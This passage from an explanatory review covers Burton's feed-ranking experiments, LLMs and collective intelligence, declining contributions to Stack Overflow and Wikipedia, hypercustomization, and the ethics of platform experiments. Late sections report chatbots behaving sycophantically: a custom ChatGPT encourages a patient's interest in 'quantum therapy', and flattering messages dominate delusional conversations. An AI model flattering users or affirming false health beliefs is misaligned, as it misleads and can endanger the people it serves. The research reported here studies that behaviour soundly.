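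The researchers measured consensus as the drop in the variance of beliefs on the three opinion topics, and accuracy as the drop in error on the three forecasts. They compared rankings using the probability of superiority, the chance that a random group from one condition did better than a random group from another. A value of 50 percent means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging-based: consensus | Intelligence-based: collective accuracy | Intelligence-based: individual accuracy |
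|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement-based | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement-based | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging-based ranking beat only personalized engagement-based ranking on consensus. It did worse than both random posts and intelligence-based ranking, though the latter had not been designed for consensus. Intelligence-based ranking did better on accuracy than three of the alternatives but much worse than ordinary engagement-based ranking.

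That loss complicates Burton's case against engagement. Participants found the ordinary engagement feeds the least civil and most emotional, yet people who saw them improved their forecasts more than people who saw the intelligence-based feeds. The personalized engagement feeds did worst on both consensus and accuracy. Besides personalization, the two versions differed in how they treated downvotes. Only the ordinary version counted them, so a post that many people hated could reach that feed but not the personalized one.

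Participants liked the personalized feeds best, rating the posts more insightful than in any other condition and giving them more upvotes and fewer downvotes. This is partly because the algorithm chose posts that similar people had already upvoted. Still, these feeds also left participants the worst informed, which supports the commercial objection Burton had called an open question.

### How strong the evidence is

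Burton and colleagues report partial support for both bridging-based and intelligence-based ranking. They had decided in advance that a ranking would count as partially supported if it scored above 51 percent against any one of the other four. This criterion is easy to meet, because even if all five rankings were equally good, their scores would still differ by chance, and any ranking that did not come last would probably qualify.

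The experiment also tested very few posts. Everyone in the ordinary engagement condition saw the same nine posts about the three forecasts, so that condition may have succeeded because a few persuasive arguments happened to favour the correct outcome. Another condition might have done best with a different set of 12 posts per topic, or in a different month on the stock market. The researchers describe the results as highly specific to each topic.

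The probabilities of superiority can seem more precise than they are. Each condition had about 200 participants, from whom the researchers drew 10,000 different groups of 100, so any two groups from the same condition had about 50 members in common. Drawing more groups added no evidence beyond those 200 people. The researchers avoided significance tests because they could have made any difference look significant by drawing more groups.

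The strength of that evidence can be estimated using the standard error, which is how much the average of the whole sample would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. When each group is half the sample, the group averages vary by about the same amount. If the three topics had behaved alike, a probability of 67 percent would mean that two rankings differed by less than half a standard error. Researchers usually look for a difference of about two standard errors, which would correspond to 97.5 percent. Even the defeat at 17 percent would be a difference of only about one standard error.

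The same reasoning applies to what the researchers call "large effect sizes". The researchers convert the 67 percent into a difference of 0.61 standard deviations between groups, but the same difference would be only about 0.04 standard deviations among individuals. The topics did not behave alike, so some effects on single topics may be much firmer than the averages suggest, and others may go in the opposite direction.

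The press releases are more optimistic. In the University of Copenhagen's release, Burton says that the intelligence algorithm improved accuracy "compared with both random and engagement-based ranking". It did so only compared with personalized engagement-based ranking. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports the partial support and the differences between topics, but writes in its summary that bridging-based ranking can help promote consensus, without mentioning that random posts did better. In the same release, Lorenz-Spreen calls the algorithms highly simplified and warns that a better feed has little value if users leave the platform.

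A field experiment on the social network Bluesky offers some evidence about real users. William Brady, whose work on moral contagion Burton had disputed, led the study, which was published in *Nature*. According to Northwestern University (2026), his team tested different feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Engagement-based feeds increased political content and moral outrage and made users worse at judging social norms. Feeds that showed the newest posts first, or used a new algorithm to vary what people saw, exposed users to less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) adds that the engagement-based algorithm amplified moral and emotional posts.

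The Bluesky study is much closer to ordinary social media use than a study that shows people three posts on a survey page. It strengthens the case that engagement-based ranking causes social harm, and it suggests that an alternative would not necessarily drive users away. The good result for newest-first feeds also counts against Burton's low opinion of them. But the study measured what people saw, how they liked it and how they perceived others, so it does not show that a different feed would make anyone's factual beliefs more accurate.

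### Regulation

In the University of Copenhagen press release, Burton and his colleagues suggest that political regulation may be necessary, because platforms may not adopt new algorithms that threaten their business. In 2023 Burton had put more hope in companies finding it profitable to do good.

The feed experiment does not show which algorithm lawmakers should require. Bridging-based ranking produced less consensus than random posts, and intelligence-based ranking was less accurate than a simple count of votes. A law could instead require platforms to let users choose how their feeds are ranked, or to open feeds to other companies' ranking tools. Neither approach depends on knowing in advance which ranking is best. Burton favoured both ideas in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay but did not propose making them compulsory.

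## Views on large language models and on the ethics of platform experiments, 2024 to 2026

Burton's feed experiment was about which human-written posts people see, but LLMs let people get an answer without reading anyone's posts. In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, five or six researchers at a Max Planck Institute retreat in Berlin began discussing what this meant for collective intelligence. They invited others working on similar questions, and the group grew to 28.

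### The 2024 paper

*How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues) appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2024. It is a perspective article that brings together arguments and existing research but reports no new experiment. The 28 authors treat LLMs both as a product of collective intelligence, because companies train them on text written by huge numbers of people, and as a tool that groups can use.

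The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* describes the main benefits and risks. LLMs can widen participation by translating discussions or helping with writing, so that people who know the subject but not the language can contribute on more equal terms. They can also speed up idea generation. A company looking for product ideas would normally have to recruit a crowd and collect its suggestions, but a model can produce a list almost instantly.

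Burton and his co-authors also expect LLMs to help groups find agreement. Large groups know more than small ones, but their discussions are harder to follow. A model can add relevant information, summarize the different opinions and draft a statement that most members might accept.

The first risk is that people will stop contributing to shared sources of knowledge such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. When someone asks a chatbot instead, the exchange leaves no public answer for others to find. If this becomes the norm, models owned by a few companies may replace knowledge that anyone could read and correct.

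Another risk is that LLMs will leave minority views out of their answers. Suppose 70 percent of the relevant text online takes one side of a question. A model that always gives the most probable answer will take that side every time, and its users will never see the other 30 percent. They may then assume that nearly everyone agrees, which is false consensus. Burton and his colleagues also warn of pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that the majority accepts a norm, and ask how to prevent LLMs from making people's knowledge more uniform.

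They recommend that developers disclose the sources of their training data and accept external audits and monitoring. They also want more diversity in how developers build and train the models, according to the Lamarr Institute's *How Large Language Models Affect Social Collaboration*. Disclosure would help outsiders check whose views are in the data, and audits could test which views appear in the models' answers, but neither would give people a new reason to write for Wikipedia.

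Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, counted 10 news outlets and 116 X users discussing the article by Burton and colleagues. By May 2026 the article had 84 citations in the Scopus database, according to Burton's University of Copenhagen profile.

### What Burton says in his own name

In press statements about the paper, Burton focused on minority views. He told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that these views might be "unrepresented" in a model's answers. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever* has a more cautious version of the quote, in which he says that LLMs "can sometimes overlook minority perspectives". His co-author Anita Williams Woolley emphasized the opportunities for collaboration more, but also called for care to maintain diversity.

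In an interview about the paper, Burton compared asking an LLM a question to a condensed form of crowdsourcing. The model learns from text by many people, and developers then usually adjust it by asking people which of several answers they prefer. Its answer resembles the one many people have given to similar questions. But a model differs from a wise crowd in the usual sense because people who write a lot online influence the training text more than people who write little, and many of them repeat one another.

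Burton worried that everyone using the same model would be like everyone consulting the same person. He thought the small number of companies that dominate the market made this worse. He was more hopeful about using LLMs to support public deliberation and to challenge people's beliefs, and cited a study in which a model persuaded conspiracy theorists to change their minds. He often asks models to criticize his arguments, but finds he has to ask for honest criticism because they tend to agree with him. He said models may become less useful as critics if developers keep training them on what users like.

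According to the Computational Social Science Lab, Burton also commented in February 2025 on how AI affects human memory for a *Nature* news article, *Are the Internet and AI affecting our memory* (Pearson, 2025).

He has said little about the wider risks of AI. In his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he listed disruptive AI among the global challenges that societies need to judge accurately, along with pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. As an example, he wrote that if the immediate risk from climate change is much higher than the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), it makes sense to give climate change more money and attention. He did not estimate either risk or say which he thought was higher.

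### Have people stopped contributing?

Evidence for this concern already existed when the paper came out. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) covers Stack Overflow questions from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. The researchers classified questions by difficulty and by how much material the site already had on the topic, a rough measure of what a model could have learned. Almost all of the fall in easy questions was in topics with plenty of existing material. Difficult questions increased regardless of how much material there was.

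In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT writes on the same subject with articles that do not. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they estimated ChatGPT's effect as the extra decline among the similar articles, which assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Among new and popular articles, both editing and views fell more for the similar ones.

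Wikipedia is also losing readers to AI summaries in search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that Google's AI Overviews reduce search visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. The estimate covers reading, not contributing, but people who never visit a page are unlikely to correct it.

Contributions fell mostly where a chatbot could substitute well. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Stack Overflow questions fell after ChatGPT's release but Reddit, a general discussion site, was unaffected. Burton and his co-authors wrote about people losing the motivation to contribute, but much of this evidence fits the simpler explanation that people no longer need to ask others the easy questions.

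Fewer easy questions may do little harm if the site already has the answers, but losing newcomers could matter more. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* reports that the decline came mainly from newer users, while experienced contributors remained active. If beginners stop joining, the site may eventually run short of experts.

### Are people becoming more alike?

Burton said in the interview that groups using LLMs often produce more uniform work than groups without them, even when their members write different prompts. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) cites one example, a 2024 paper in which Doshi and Hauser reported that generative AI made individuals more creative but their collective output less diverse.

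More recent measurements of conversations suggest that influence runs in both directions. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o. The model adapted to the user's language mostly at the start, while users gradually moved towards the model's style, for example in their use of pronouns. Another study, which covered 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, found that chatbots adapted to users more than the reverse, though the models were older.

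If many people move towards the same model, they could become more like one another. But these two studies measured language, and people can write in a similar style while holding different opinions. The studies are therefore weak evidence for the more serious claim that LLMs make people think alike.

More uniform opinions would not always make a group less accurate either. Take the three forecasters from the first section, who gave 60, 80 and 100 percent for an event that then happened. Now suppose that each of them consults the same model and moves halfway towards its forecast:

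| Model's forecast | Group's forecasts | Variance | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 80, 100 | 266.7 | 400 |
| 96 | 78, 88, 98 | 66.7 | 144 |
| 70 | 65, 75, 85 | 66.7 | 625 |

The group's variance falls by three-quarters in both cases, but the group becomes more accurate with the good forecast and less accurate with the bad one. The danger Burton describes is greatest when many groups rely on one model, because they will all make its mistakes at the same time.

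### Hypercustomization

In 2025 Burton and six co-authors described almost the opposite problem, in which a model gives each person the answer that suits them. They call this hypercustomization in *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Hypercustomization Capabilities*, on which Burton is third author after Abels and Lopez-Lopez.

Hypercustomization means that a model adapts its answers to a user's preferences, including unstated ones. It can pick up on tone, intent and meaning, and adjust as the conversation continues. Unlike a social media feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can write something new to fit one person's beliefs. The authors warn that this could reinforce false beliefs, spread misinformation and increase polarization.

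The two warnings are compatible, because a model might give everyone the same answer to a neutral question but match its answer to any opinion a user reveals.

Abels and colleagues identify four obstacles to reducing these risks:

- **Opaque applications.** Outsiders cannot easily tell how a company has trained or configured its product.
- **Opaque interactions.** Users may not realize how an answer has changed to suit them. The conversations are also mostly private, so researchers and regulators have little to examine.
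- **Overreliance.** People may trust an answer too much to check it.
- **Ineffective warnings.** A message telling users that the system makes mistakes may not change how they use it.

Five of the seven authors, without Burton, gave an example in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2025). They wrote to ChatGPT as a frightened patient who distrusts conventional treatment and is interested in "quantum therapy". The standard version, then running the model o1, responded sympathetically but pointed out the lack of scientific evidence. A custom version, which they had instructed to be friendlier and more engaging, encouraged the patient's interest and did not question the therapy.

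This shows that weakening a safeguard takes little effort, since ordinary users can make custom versions too. It does not show how often this happens or whether such answers change what patients do. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also note that the 2025 hypercustomization paper classed social companions, chatbots people use for company, as high-risk. Conversations with these chatbots are open-ended and can drift into health advice.

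Augustin and colleagues drew on the idea of hypercustomization in their review of delusions that people develop or elaborate while talking to chatbots. They cited a study of 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations, in which more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (too quick to flatter or agree with the user). The study focused on delusional conversations, so its results don't establish how common the problem is among ordinary users. The reviewers proposed the term "hyperpersonalized generation" for content that fits a person's own ideas and history, because they thought hypercustomization mainly concerned the form of communication. However, the original definition of hypercustomization already includes meaning and intent, so the two ideas overlap considerably.

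### Public attitudes to platform experiments

Researchers often study how platforms affect people through field experiments, in which they change something on a real platform and observe how users react. Some do not ask for consent, because asking can change the behaviour they want to study. In a well-known case from 2014, Facebook changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without their knowledge to see whether emotions spread between people. Burton's feed experiment avoided this problem by using recruited participants.

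*Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people in the United States who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit. Of the 500 people recruited, 499 finished the survey. Most, 84.8 percent, were at least slightly aware that academics sometimes use social media data. When asked which methods academics had used in experiments, 66 percent selected fake accounts, 52 percent private messages and 43 percent public posts on users' profiles. An *Author Correction* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2025) fixed the chart of these answers, which had the bars in the wrong places.

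Participants then read short descriptions of four real experiments. Researchers had sent users private messages, replied publicly to hate speech, encouraged people to subscribe to certain content, or corrected users who had posted false political news. Participants generally found the procedures somewhat acceptable. On a scale from −2 to 2, liberals rated them 0.37 points higher than conservatives on average, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

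Respondents were most concerned about consent and about whether researchers disclosed the study afterwards. Some 38 percent rated participants' awareness of the study as extremely important to their level of concern, compared with 21 percent for the type of data and 11 percent for how long researchers collected it. Respondents also cared more about the kind of intervention than about whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

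The survey is a useful first look, but it probably overstates the public's tolerance. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and 276 were liberal and 131 conservative. The scientists who ran the four experiments had also approved the descriptions.

### Involving users in setting the rules

Straub and Burton (2025) argue in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* that users should help write the rules. Researchers want valuable data, platforms want to protect their business, and users want control over what happens to them. University ethics committees review academic experiments, but Straub and Burton think these committees have not kept up with what researchers can now do on a live platform.

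They propose workshops where users and researchers design consent procedures together, and citizen juries of randomly selected users to review particular studies. Jurors would be paid, and independent facilitators would stop platforms or researchers from dominating. Small groups could also try an intervention first and report whether it felt intrusive or unfair.

Straub and Burton also suggest rules for stopping an experiment early if it starts to cause harm. One of their examples is the political corrections study, which participants had rated in the survey. Researchers replied with corrections to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false news, and this led those users to share more low-quality, partisan and toxic content. A jury might not have foreseen this, so a stopping rule would probably have protected users better than prior approval.

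The obvious objection is that involving users takes time and money, and that many will not want to take part. Straub and Burton reply that decades of research on citizen deliberation show that people can handle complex decisions with the right support. Their reply addresses doubts about users' competence better than doubts about cost.

It is also unclear how much power users would have. Straub and Burton call the juries "critical decision-making bodies", but researchers could choose whether to consult them and ethics committees would keep the final say. A researcher who expected a jury to object could avoid consulting it, unless the ethics committee insisted.
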